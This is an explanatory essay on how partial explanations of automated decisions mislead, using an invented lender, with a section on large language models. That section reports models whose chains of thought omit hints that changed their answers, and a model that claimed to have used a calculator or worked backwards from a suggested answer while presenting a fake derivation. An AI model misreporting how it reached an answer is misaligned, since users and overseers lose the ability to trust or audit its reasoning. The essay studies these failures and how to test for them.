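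Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision, so nobody can show that the provider chose the wrong explanation. This is convincing for attributions, which depend on a starting value that somebody has to choose. It is less convincing for single statements. The claim that B would have passed with three cards is either true or false, and the bank can be caught lying about it. It is harder to settle whether the bank should have mentioned the cards or the postcode.

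The bank's interests are also not always opposed to the applicant's. If A closes three accounts and becomes a reliable borrower, both benefit. The argument is therefore strongest when someone wants to challenge a decision, which is one of the main purposes of the European right to an explanation, and weaker when someone wants advice on reapplying.

### Fixing the method in advance

An obvious remedy is to take the choice away from the provider. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which method to use in each situation, with input from the people affected. Until then, they would require companies to disclose their method and settings. Disclosure would stop the bank from switching methods between applicants. If the settings included the random numbers, it would also stop the bank from rerunning a method until it liked the result.

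But a fixed rule, even one that sounds fair, can hide a factor from everyone. Suppose the law required the invented bank to name the one change that would raise an applicant's score most. Its letters would never mention the postcode, which lowers a score by only 10 points. Everyone the bank refuses has either a recent default, which lowers the score by 30, or a number of cards that scores 25 points less than three cards would. A bank that helped to write the law could propose this rule and then follow it exactly.

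A rule that requires lenders to mention the postcode whenever it alone reversed a decision would work better here. But the bank could then replace the postcode in its model with the applicant's branch. Bordt and colleagues argue more generally that several models may predict equally well but lead to different explanations, and that an examiner would find it hard to argue that the company should have chosen another model. Both papers rely on argument to make their case for or against fixed methods, and neither tests such a rule on lenders.

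### Giving auditors access

An auditor who can submit invented applicants to the model can find the postcode deduction without the letter by submitting two copies of B's application that differ only in postcode. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise examiners to ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly. The auditing tool in the fairwashing experiment also detected the problem in the real model and missed it only in the surrogate.

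Such tests can miss bias. Changing the postcode has no effect if the model uses the branch instead, so the auditor also has to compare approval rates among real applicants from different areas. Any invented applicants should be realistic because, as Bordt and colleagues point out, a company can change how its model treats unrealistic inputs without affecting its real decisions. Goethals and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who altered biased models so that their decisions stayed biased while explanations from LIME and SHAP, which test a model on artificial inputs, looked harmless.

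The advice to ignore explanations also goes too far. If the bank gives good advice to some applicants and useless advice to others with the same score, the discrimination is in the letters. No test of the model would find it, so an auditor has to compare the letters as well. The letters also let applicants spot false records, such as the default in A's file.

An auditor with full access to the code and training data could check whether the company had implemented its methods properly and retrain the model with other settings. That takes staff and money, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an auditor could do it for a system that a large team had built.

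Schneider and colleagues tested what outsiders can do without access. They proved that an omission is detectable if two cases differ only in the hidden factor and get different decisions. B could look for a neighbouring applicant with the same finances and a different postcode, but such pairs may not exist or may be hard to find. So they also built programs to look for deception in large collections of decisions and explanations. With labelled examples to learn from, the programs were over 90% accurate at spotting strong distortions. For very slight ones, accuracy rarely passed 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

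Another program needed no labelled examples. It trained 35 imitations of the hidden model on that model's reported decisions, explained the imitations, and checked whether the company's explanations differed noticeably from theirs. This reliably caught even small omissions, which is encouraging for consumer organisations. But the omitted factors were randomly chosen words in texts, and the imitations have to resemble the real model. A consumer organisation would also need data on the applicants the bank approved. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model, because access makes detection much easier.

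### Requiring several explanations

If the bank had to give three counterfactuals, it would have to mention the postcode to B, who has only three. In the German data, each applicant has more than 100, so the lender would be almost as free as before to choose which ones to give.

Letting the recipient choose the question would help more. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other law students a program that let them explore different explanations of the biased bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, which is close to the share among students who saw the model itself. Six people are too few to show how well this works, and law students know to ask about race, while an applicant might never think to ask about a postcode. The program's answers must also be accurate, so someone would still need to check it.

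### Using a transparent model

The invented bank could publish its points table. B could then see the deduction for the postcode, and a misleading letter would achieve little because anyone could compare it with the table. Bordt and colleagues expected transparent models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had examined such models in adversarial settings. In 2023, Goethals and colleagues saw no way to manipulate the explanations of transparent models and recommended giving these models more attention for high-stakes decisions.

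The bail experiment offers some indirect evidence, because its "black box" was a readable list of rules. Nearly everyone who saw it noticed the race and gender rules and refused to trust it. People can spot a forbidden factor in a transparent model if the factor is listed by name and the company uses the model it publishes. LaundryML's rule lists are just as readable as that model, so an auditor would have to check the published rules against actual decisions.

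Even an honestly published model can discriminate in ways that readers miss. Suppose a court replaced the biased bail model with the rules that mentioned none of the four facts. These rules would be completely transparent, but they would still make the same decision as the biased model in about 97% of cases. Of the students who saw the rules, 70% trusted the model behind them. Someone would have to compare the outcomes for defendants of different races to find the discrimination.

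## How partial are the explanations we have of large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It has no points table for a lender to publish. Suppose the invented bank replaces its points table with one of these models. The model reads B's application, writes three paragraphs of reasoning about B's finances and ends with "refuse". Researchers call reasoning that a model writes out before its answer a chain of thought, and companies now train "reasoning models" to produce long ones. B could easily take the three paragraphs for a record of how the model reached its decision.

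The bank's developers could instead trace which parts of the network led to the word "refuse". Either account would leave out a great deal.

### Planting a hint and reading the reasoning

In the hint test, testers ask a model the same question with and without a cue, such as a note that an expert favours answer C. If the cue changes the answer to C, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought.

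Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so long reasoning isn't necessarily complete.

These percentages are easy to misread. The rate is

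$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that the hint changed}}$$

so it doesn't show how often hints change answers. Suppose hints change 10 of one model's answers and its reasoning never admits it, while they change 200 of another's and its reasoning admits 160. The second model has the far better rate, 80% against zero, but it also has 40 hidden influences to the first model's 10.

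Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, with 498 questions at undergraduate level or above. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on a model's training and family than on its size. The rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and for sycophancy hints (53.9%), which play on a model's tendency to agree with its user. Young had expected it to be lowest for hints hidden in metadata or in grading code. If the sycophancy rate carried over to the bank, the model could fail to mention a loan officer's remark that B looks like a bad risk in almost half the cases where the remark changed the decision.

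The exact figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In another paper, Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three automatic methods and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods can disagree because a chain that begins "The user thinks it's C, but let me check each option" mentions the hint without admitting that it had any effect. A gap of a few points between two models could therefore come from the choice of method alone, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to explain this way. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025), a study of more than 9,000 test cases, also reports systematic underreporting.

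People who see only the final answer learn even less. In Young's keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and the models weren't asked what had influenced them. Either way, if a bank kept the chain and sent B only the answer, B would miss most of the acknowledgements.

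### Leaving out the hint and making up a calculation

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network does many things at once, and a chain of thought has to turn them into a single line of prose, so it will leave some out. Many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, and in some models more than half did. The models also mentioned the hints much more often when they could use more computation to answer.

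This seems right about what the test measures. If the model's reasoning about B mentions only the six credit cards and the income, every sentence in it may be true, but B would still conclude that the postcode didn't matter. An auditor could pay for the larger computing budget, but B would see only what the bank's settings produced.

Some chains of thought contain false statements. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, while it worked on a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. The model can't calculate this directly. In one version, the output stated that the model had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of any real calculation. In another, the prompt mentioned that a person had worked the problem out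 by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the network worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and the chain of thought presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning led to those instead. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model always did the real calculation, whatever answer they suggested. So the same model can write real and fake derivations that look alike. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they knew roughly what they were looking for.

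In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The cosine example supports "not sufficient" well, but the text could still be useful as evidence. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains may meet the weaker requirement of correlating with the behaviour people want to detect, even if they fail the strict one of mirroring the model's computation.

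How much we can learn from a chain depends on whether it mentions the factor. In the earlier example, the bank refuses 250 of 1,000 applicants, 50 of them only because of their postcode. Suppose the language model makes the same decisions, and its reasoning mentions the postcode in 40% of those 50 cases and in no others. An auditor who reads all 250 chains finds 20 that mention the postcode, enough to start an investigation. But B, whose chain doesn't mention it, learns very little. Of the 230 people with such chains, 30 were refused because of their postcode, so B's chance of being one of them falls only from 20% to 13%. If the rate were 90%, it would fall to about 2%. Nobody knows the real rate for postcodes, and it could differ a lot from the rate for planted hints. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful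 ones.

The bank could avoid part of the problem by using the language model for only part of the decision. Lyu and colleagues, whom Young also cites, have a model translate a question into a computer program, which then produces the answer. Similarly, the bank's model could fill in the points table from B's documents, and the table would calculate the score. Anyone could check the arithmetic, but not how the model turned the documents into entries. The method also fails for open-ended questions that nobody can write as a program.

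### Tracing an answer through the network

Lindsey and colleagues saw the backwards calculation in an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps inside a model that lead to one word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through many layers. In each layer, a part called attention moves information between tokens, and then a set of neurons processes the information at each token. Single neurons are hard to label because most respond to many unrelated things.

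The researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the neurons' combined output from a large set of "features", 30 million in the case of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a replacement model, which is a surrogate in the sense used for LIME.

Left to itself, the replacement model is a rather poor copy. For a small 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest cases were excluded.) For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add the missing amounts back in as "error nodes" and fix the attention at the values it had in the original. The corrected version then produces exactly the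 same output as the original, and the links between features become simple sums:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t} \qquad\qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is, $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its connection to feature $t$, and $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. The contributions add up like the points in the invented bank's table.

The full graph can have millions of links, so a program removes those that matter least. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph links Dallas to Texas, then links Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also links Dallas directly to Austin. The explanation "The model worked out that Dallas is in Texas" is therefore true but partial, because it omits the direct link, which also contributed to the answer.

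The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original and activated the California features, the answer changed to Sacramento.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

The corrected replacement model always gives the same output as the original model because the error nodes make up any difference. But the surrogate that penalised a bank branch showed that matching outputs don't prove two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether these two do by making the same change inside both. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later (0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction), but became less similar with every layer after that.

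An error node shows anyone who can read the graph how much is missing, but not what is missing. That is more than LIME's users usually get. On one unusual prompt, nearly all the nodes over the prompt's words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model had refused the request.

Other gaps are not visible in the graph. Because the method takes attention as given, it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph traces the model's answer, B, to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, which is the step that most needs explaining. Fixing the attention is an idealization that works for some prompts but not for this one. The hint tests also use multiple-choice questions, so these graphs may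 be weakest where people most want to check the reasoning. Researchers have since begun to extend the method to attention.

The graphs also show only active features, but the model's output can depend on a feature being off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer" that are on by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model made up facts about someone, a developer would need to know why those features were off, but the standard graph doesn't include them.

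Ameisen and colleagues also prune their graphs. They measure how much of the important input to a graph's nodes comes from labelled parts rather than from errors or parts that were pruned away. For one prompt about an acronym, they pruned the graph to four sizes.

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The usual setting leaves 55 nodes here, and people simplify the published diagrams further by merging nodes by hand. Making the graph easier to read makes it less complete. The score covers only what the replacement model can represent, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the graph explains 70% of the answer.

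Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure reflects their own judgement of when they had learned something, not how much of the model they had explained, and they add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published examples are the successes. In one of the best known, the model chose a rhyme before it wrote the line, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan the other rhymes or the method missed the plans.

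### Words that a model is ready to produce

A newer method is cheaper and much less detailed. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does. They measure how a small change in the model's internal state at one layer affects its final state, and average this over a thousand prompts:

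$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the state at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The Jacobian lens multiplies a state by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into scores for every token. This gives a ranked list of words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce.

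For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, this kind of swap produced the expected answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

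How much of a model's activity an explanation covers is a bad measure of how much it explains. The lens never captures more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal state. But when the researchers split each unspoken concept into the part the lens captures and the rest, swapping the captured part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it in only 28%. Swapping the remainder worked mostly by feeding back into the captured part, and when the researchers blocked this route, the figure fell from 28% to 6%.

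A developer could still misread the lists by assuming that the model uses everything on them, or that they include everything it uses. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model Spanish passages and swapped the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was on the list in every case, so its presence there doesn't prove that the model used it. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared on the list.

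The method also finds only concepts whose name is a single token, and it doesn't show how they fit together. If a list for B's application contained "postcode", "risk" and "refuse", a developer couldn't tell whether the postcode had raised the model's estimate of the risk or had no effect on it. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as a way to pick out outputs for review that takes little compute, but they don't consider it sufficient for monitoring a model, partly because it can miss well-practised computations. The evidence I have described so far comes from Anthropic's own models and staff.

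### What a developer could conclude

A developer can use each of these accounts to identify possible causes of a decision and then test them. If a chain of thought mentions the postcode, or "postcode" appears in the lens, the developer can change the postcode or suppress the matching features and see whether the decision changes. If it does, that is good evidence that the postcode influenced the decision on that one application. The finding may not hold for the next application, because an attribution graph describes a single prompt, and error nodes and attention differ from prompt to prompt.

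The model may have used the postcode even if none of these explanations shows it. The postcode could be missing from the chain because the model left it out, from the graph because it acted through attention, and from the lens because the model used it automatically. If it were missing from all three, I would be somewhat reassured, but I would still want the auditor's paired applications. The internal methods are more useful for finding out how the postcode matters than whether it does. The model might associate the postcode with unpaid debts, or with the people who live there. The bank would need to know which to fix the fault, and the paired applications can't be used to find out.

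Lindsey and colleagues' cosine example is encouraging because the graph showed reasoning that the text had misrepresented. But they had a clear guess before they started. A developer who doesn't suspect the postcode would have to spot it among hundreds of features.

### What B could conclude

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attempts to explain a model's decisions to its users from attempts to interpret how it works for developers and experts in the field. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues think the first kind has mostly failed, and would rather have experts test and certify what AI systems produce. For a medical model, that may well protect patients better than an explanation would. It would do less for someone in A's position, because a certificate that the bank's model is right 95% of the time wouldn't tell A that the model had counted another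 customer's default.

B can treat a chain of thought as an argument. If it contains the false claim that B has seven credit cards, B can complain, whether or not the error affected the decision. If it includes the claim that people with six cards usually default, B can ask for the evidence. But B can't conclude that the listed factors affected the decision, that unlisted ones didn't, or that closing three accounts would change the answer. Only the bank can check the last of these, by running B's application again with three cards, preferably several times in case the answer varies.

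Attribution graphs and lens readouts would be of almost no direct use to B, who is more likely to come across them in the news. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the lens to the public by comparing what it finds with the part of our brain activity that we can describe and control. The comparison helps people grasp the idea quickly, but it might also lead them to think that researchers can now read everything a model is "thinking". Lindsey and colleagues call their own examples existence proofs, so readers can properly conclude only that a certain mechanism operates in certain cases.

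B is likely to trust a long chain more than it deserves. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, though the answers were no more accurate. The study didn't cover hidden influences, but in Chen and colleagues' tests the chains that concealed a hint were the longer ones. If both results hold for loans, the applicants whose explanations leave out the most may also find them the most convincing. The bank would do better to send B two sentences it has checked by rerunning the application than three unchecked paragraphs.

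## How should a study test whether a partial explanation is good enough?

The bank can check that the two sentences in its letter are true by rerunning B's application, but this doesn't show what B will conclude from them. Asking applicants whether the letter satisfies them, as many researchers do with their own explanations, wouldn't show this either, because people can be just as satisfied with an explanation that contains no information.

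### Satisfied with nothing

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues tested placebic explanations, or empty reasons, on 120 people at a library photocopier. A researcher asked each person for permission to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if given the placebic explanation "because I have to make copies".

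In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with a nutrition app. Thirty people with an IT background chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones. For example, the placebic group read that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Trust ratings were fairly close for placebic and real explanations, though six people with real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three with placebic ones.

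Groups of ten are too small to show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. The placebic text about the meals also wasn't quite empty, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result. Eiband and colleagues still usefully recommend comparing an explanation with a placebic one as well as with none, because otherwise nobody can tell whether its content made any difference.

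*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) made that comparison with 108 crowd workers who solved chess puzzles. A program recommended moves and gave either "placebic" explanations, which contained no useful information ("This move is the most advantageous"), or "actionable" ones, which the player could use again ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). On later puzzles without help, the actionable group did better than the placebic group, but not significantly better than people who had seen no explanations. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. However, the final test scores came from only 70 players, because the researchers discarded unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts, which bad explanations might have caused.

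*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), their second experiment, asked 189 participants in three equal groups to choose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the American state pension. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer after choosing. The actionable explanations added the reason, for example that someone likely to live a long time should start later to get higher monthly payments. The placebic explanations only repeated that the recommended age would pay the most. Participants then worked through ten new cases without help and earned more for better answers.

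| Explanations during practice | Average error in the final test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.52 years |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group and earned more. It also earned significantly more than the group without explanations, although the difference in errors between those two groups could have been due to chance. The placebic and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Measuring only satisfaction would have missed their differences in errors and earnings.

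Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39). But they answered the survey after seeing their test results, so they may have been rating their own success. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people who saw weak explanations of an image classifier underestimated its accuracy. So ratings can respond to the quality of an explanation, but a bank can't count on it.

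### Formulas, simple tasks and real ones

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. **Functionally-grounded** evaluation uses a formula instead of human judgement, as the agreement and removal tests do. In **human-grounded** evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output. In **application-grounded** evaluation, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and the study measures whether they do it better with the explanation. For the bank's letter, that would mean following refused applicants until they applied again.

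Formulas take little time or money to apply, and they suit methods that aren't ready for users or kinds of explanation already tested with people. Simplified tasks suit general questions, such as which wording people grasp fastest. Only application-grounded evaluation, in which people use an explanation for its real task, directly tests whether the explanation works. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not settle which formulas and simplified tasks predict how well an explanation works in real use.

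Few papers on explainable AI go beyond the first level. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted only 128 papers out of 18,254, or 0.7%, that tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" but not for "user study". They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five involved real users. Many of the tests that Suh, Hurley and colleagues found were weak. Some researchers only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no.

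Simplified tasks can lead researchers to choose the wrong explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested two kinds of explanation with photographs of meals. One showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that a simulated AI had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 crowd workers predicted the AI's answer about a meal's fat content. They did equally well with both kinds, and 62% preferred the similar meals. In the realistic task, other crowd workers judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice, and 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% with the lists.

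Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can skip it when making their own decision. They also asked 11 people to do the realistic task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the simplified task, possibly because talking made them think harder. A bank that wants to know how applicants read its letter should therefore let them read it alone, without asking them to think aloud.

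### What crowd workers can't show

Even in the realistic task, the participants weren't going to eat an actual meal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) warns that crowd workers often want to finish quickly for the money and may spend less time with a system than its real users would. They may also know more about AI than those users do. In a study by Naveed and colleagues that used crowd workers to stand in for online shoppers, 43% reported high familiarity with AI and only 1% reported low familiarity.

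Medical research has a similar gap. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers only three studies that tested how people who had experienced a particular condition used explanations. The studies in the review had an average of 34.5 participants.

A crowd worker who reads A's letter hasn't been refused the loan and won't have to close any accounts. They also can't recognise that the default belongs to a stranger unless the researchers tell them about A's past. If a wording confuses people who are paid to read it, that is a good reason to reject it, but even if they understand it, the bank still has to find out whether disappointed applicants do.

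### Five letters to A

The bank should start by specifying who the letter is for and what they need to do with it. Suppose it is for people the bank has refused, who want to apply again and need to notice if the bank has a false record about them. An auditor looking for discrimination would need a separate study.

The bank then recruits people who have recently been refused credit, asks them to imagine they are A, and gives each person one of five letters at random. All the letters begin "We have refused your application."

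| Letter | What follows |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Placebic | "This is because it did not meet our requirements for approval." |
| Partial | "We counted a recent default and your six credit cards against you. We would have approved you without the default, or with three cards." |
| Partial, with scope stated | The partial letter, then: "This holds only if nothing else changes. It does not mean that fewer cards are always better. Other factors also affected your score, but changing any one of them would not have been enough." |
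| Fullest usable | The bank's points table, with A's score worked out |

The fourth letter differs from the third only in stating limits, so the bank can tell whether stating them helps. A lender with a larger model couldn't print all of it, so it would use the most detailed account that people in a pilot study could follow.

To measure **task success**, the bank asks participants to choose a plan for A's next application and runs each plan through its model.

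| Plan | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Close three accounts | 50 | Approved |
| Close all six accounts | 25 | Refused |
| Close three accounts and take a job in the lower income band | 40 | Refused |
| Move to another postcode | 35 | Refused |

Someone who guesses has a 25% chance of being right, so the bank should also ask participants to explain their choice. The bank also gives participants a page of notes about A's finances, which shows that A has never missed a payment. It then records how many participants report the default as an error.

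The bank can find **false inferences** by using the true, false or "cannot tell" format of *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, with statements such as "Closing all six accounts would have got A the loan". The right answer depends on the letter. The points table shows that this statement is false, but readers of the partial letter can't know that, so they should answer "cannot tell". Anyone who answers "true" is wrong whichever letter they read, so the bank can compare the share of such answers across all five groups. A reader of the partial letter who answers "false" is right about the bank but has made an out-of-scope inference, which the bank should count separately. The bank should also include some statements that the letter does settle, so that people can't do well by choosing "cannot tell" every time.

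The bank also asks how confident people are in each answer, from 0 to 100. A reader who wrongly believes that fewer cards are always better may close all six accounts if they are confident, or phone the bank first if they are unsure. A month later, the bank repeats the questions to see what people remember.

None of this shows what applicants will do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) that testing the label of a medicine sold without a prescription does not predict how people will use the medicine, which the FDA often examines in a separate study. The bank could likewise follow real applicants for a year and record who reapplied, what they had changed and whether they got the loan. But American law entitles real applicants to specific reasons, so the bank could send the first two of the five letters only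 to volunteers.

The bank should set its pass marks before it collects data. The FDA advises manufacturers to choose the most important messages on a label in advance and set a target for how many people should understand each one. The label passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. Manufacturers should also include enough people with weak reading skills and identify them with a reading test, because education level is an unreliable guide to reading ability.

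### Two tests, because a letter can fail in two ways

An adequate letter has to be useful without misleading people, and a letter can meet one of these requirements but not the other. The placebic letter might produce few false beliefs because it contains so little information. The single sentence about three cards might help most people choose the right plan, yet leave them thinking that the default doesn't matter.

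The first test compares the partial letter that states its scope with the fullest usable letter. Finding no significant difference in task success would not show that the partial letter is good enough, because small studies often miss real differences. Suppose 28 of 40 people succeed with the partial letter and 32 of 40 with the full table. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the partial letter runs from 29 percentage points worse to 9 points better.

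Medical researchers handle this problem with a non-inferiority trial. They decide in advance how much worse a new treatment may be (the margin), and the treatment passes only if the data rule out anything worse. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the bank's letter passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates, letter minus table, lies above −10. In groups of 252, the letter would pass with a success rate of 79% against 81% for the table, because the lower end of the interval is about −9. It would fail with 76% against 80%, which puts the lower end at about −11.

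The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]}{D^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the expected rates in the two groups. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, which limits the risk of passing a letter that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%. The value of $z_\beta$ is 0.84, which gives the study an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion if the expected rates are correct (its power). For this first test, $D$ is the margin. If both letters really have a success rate of 80%, then

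$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.16)}{0.10^2} \approx 252$$

The second test compares the letter that states its scope with the plain partial letter, and asks whether fewer people draw a false conclusion. Suppose 70% of people do so after the plain letter and the bank expects 50% after the other. Now $D$ is the difference of 20 points. An ordinary two-sided test with a 5% error rate allows 2.5% in each direction, so $z_\alpha$ is still 1.96:

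$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.25)}{0.20^2} \approx 91$$

The first test needs more people mainly because its $D$ is half as large, and halving $D$ quadruples the sample. If the partial letter is slightly worse than the table, with a true success rate of 77%, only 7 points of the margin are left and the bank needs 540 people per group. With 63 per group, as in the Social Security experiment, the smallest margin the bank could test would be about 20 points, which would allow an extra one in five applicants to fail.

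The second test also has a weakness. If stating the scope cuts the share of people who draw a false conclusion from 70% to 50%, it has clearly helped, but the letter still misleads half its readers. The bank therefore also needs an upper limit on that share. It might require the whole confidence interval to lie below 20%, and this letter would fail.

Careless participants are a particular danger in a non-inferiority trial, because people who click through without reading make the groups look alike, which helps a bad letter pass. The placebic group helps researchers detect this problem. If the full table doesn't clearly beat the placebic letter, the study couldn't distinguish good letters from bad ones, so the partial letter's pass isn't evidence that it is good enough.

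### Who decides that ten points is acceptable?

A margin of 10 points means accepting that up to ten more applicants in every hundred may choose a plan that fails. A bank would probably accept that more readily than the applicants would.

The bank could choose the margin the way medical researchers do. According to YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy, they start with how much better the existing treatment is than a placebo, then decide how much of that benefit the new one has to preserve. Suppose 80% of people succeed with the full table and 40% with the placebic letter. The table's benefit is 40 points, and a margin of 10 preserves three-quarters of it. But if 70% succeed with the placebic letter, the benefit is only 10 points, and a letter no better than the placebic one could pass with the same margin. So the bank can't choose a sensible margin until it has tried the placebic letter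 in a pilot study.

A regulator should set how much of the benefit must be preserved, after hearing from consumer organisations, because this is a judgement about losses that applicants will bear. A clear rule would help lenders too. According to RAPS, a news outlet for regulatory professionals, a trade association has complained that the FDA's demands for evidence on nonprescription drugs are unclear, unpredictable and too burdensome. An industry group can be expected to want lighter rules, but companies can't plan a study properly without knowing what counts as a pass.

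### Rare mistakes and repeated tests

If one reader in a hundred mistook the sentence about three cards for a promise and signed a contract to buy a house, the average results would hardly change. Even if nobody in a group of 252 makes this mistake, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. At a bank that sends 10,000 refusals a year, about 120 people could make it.

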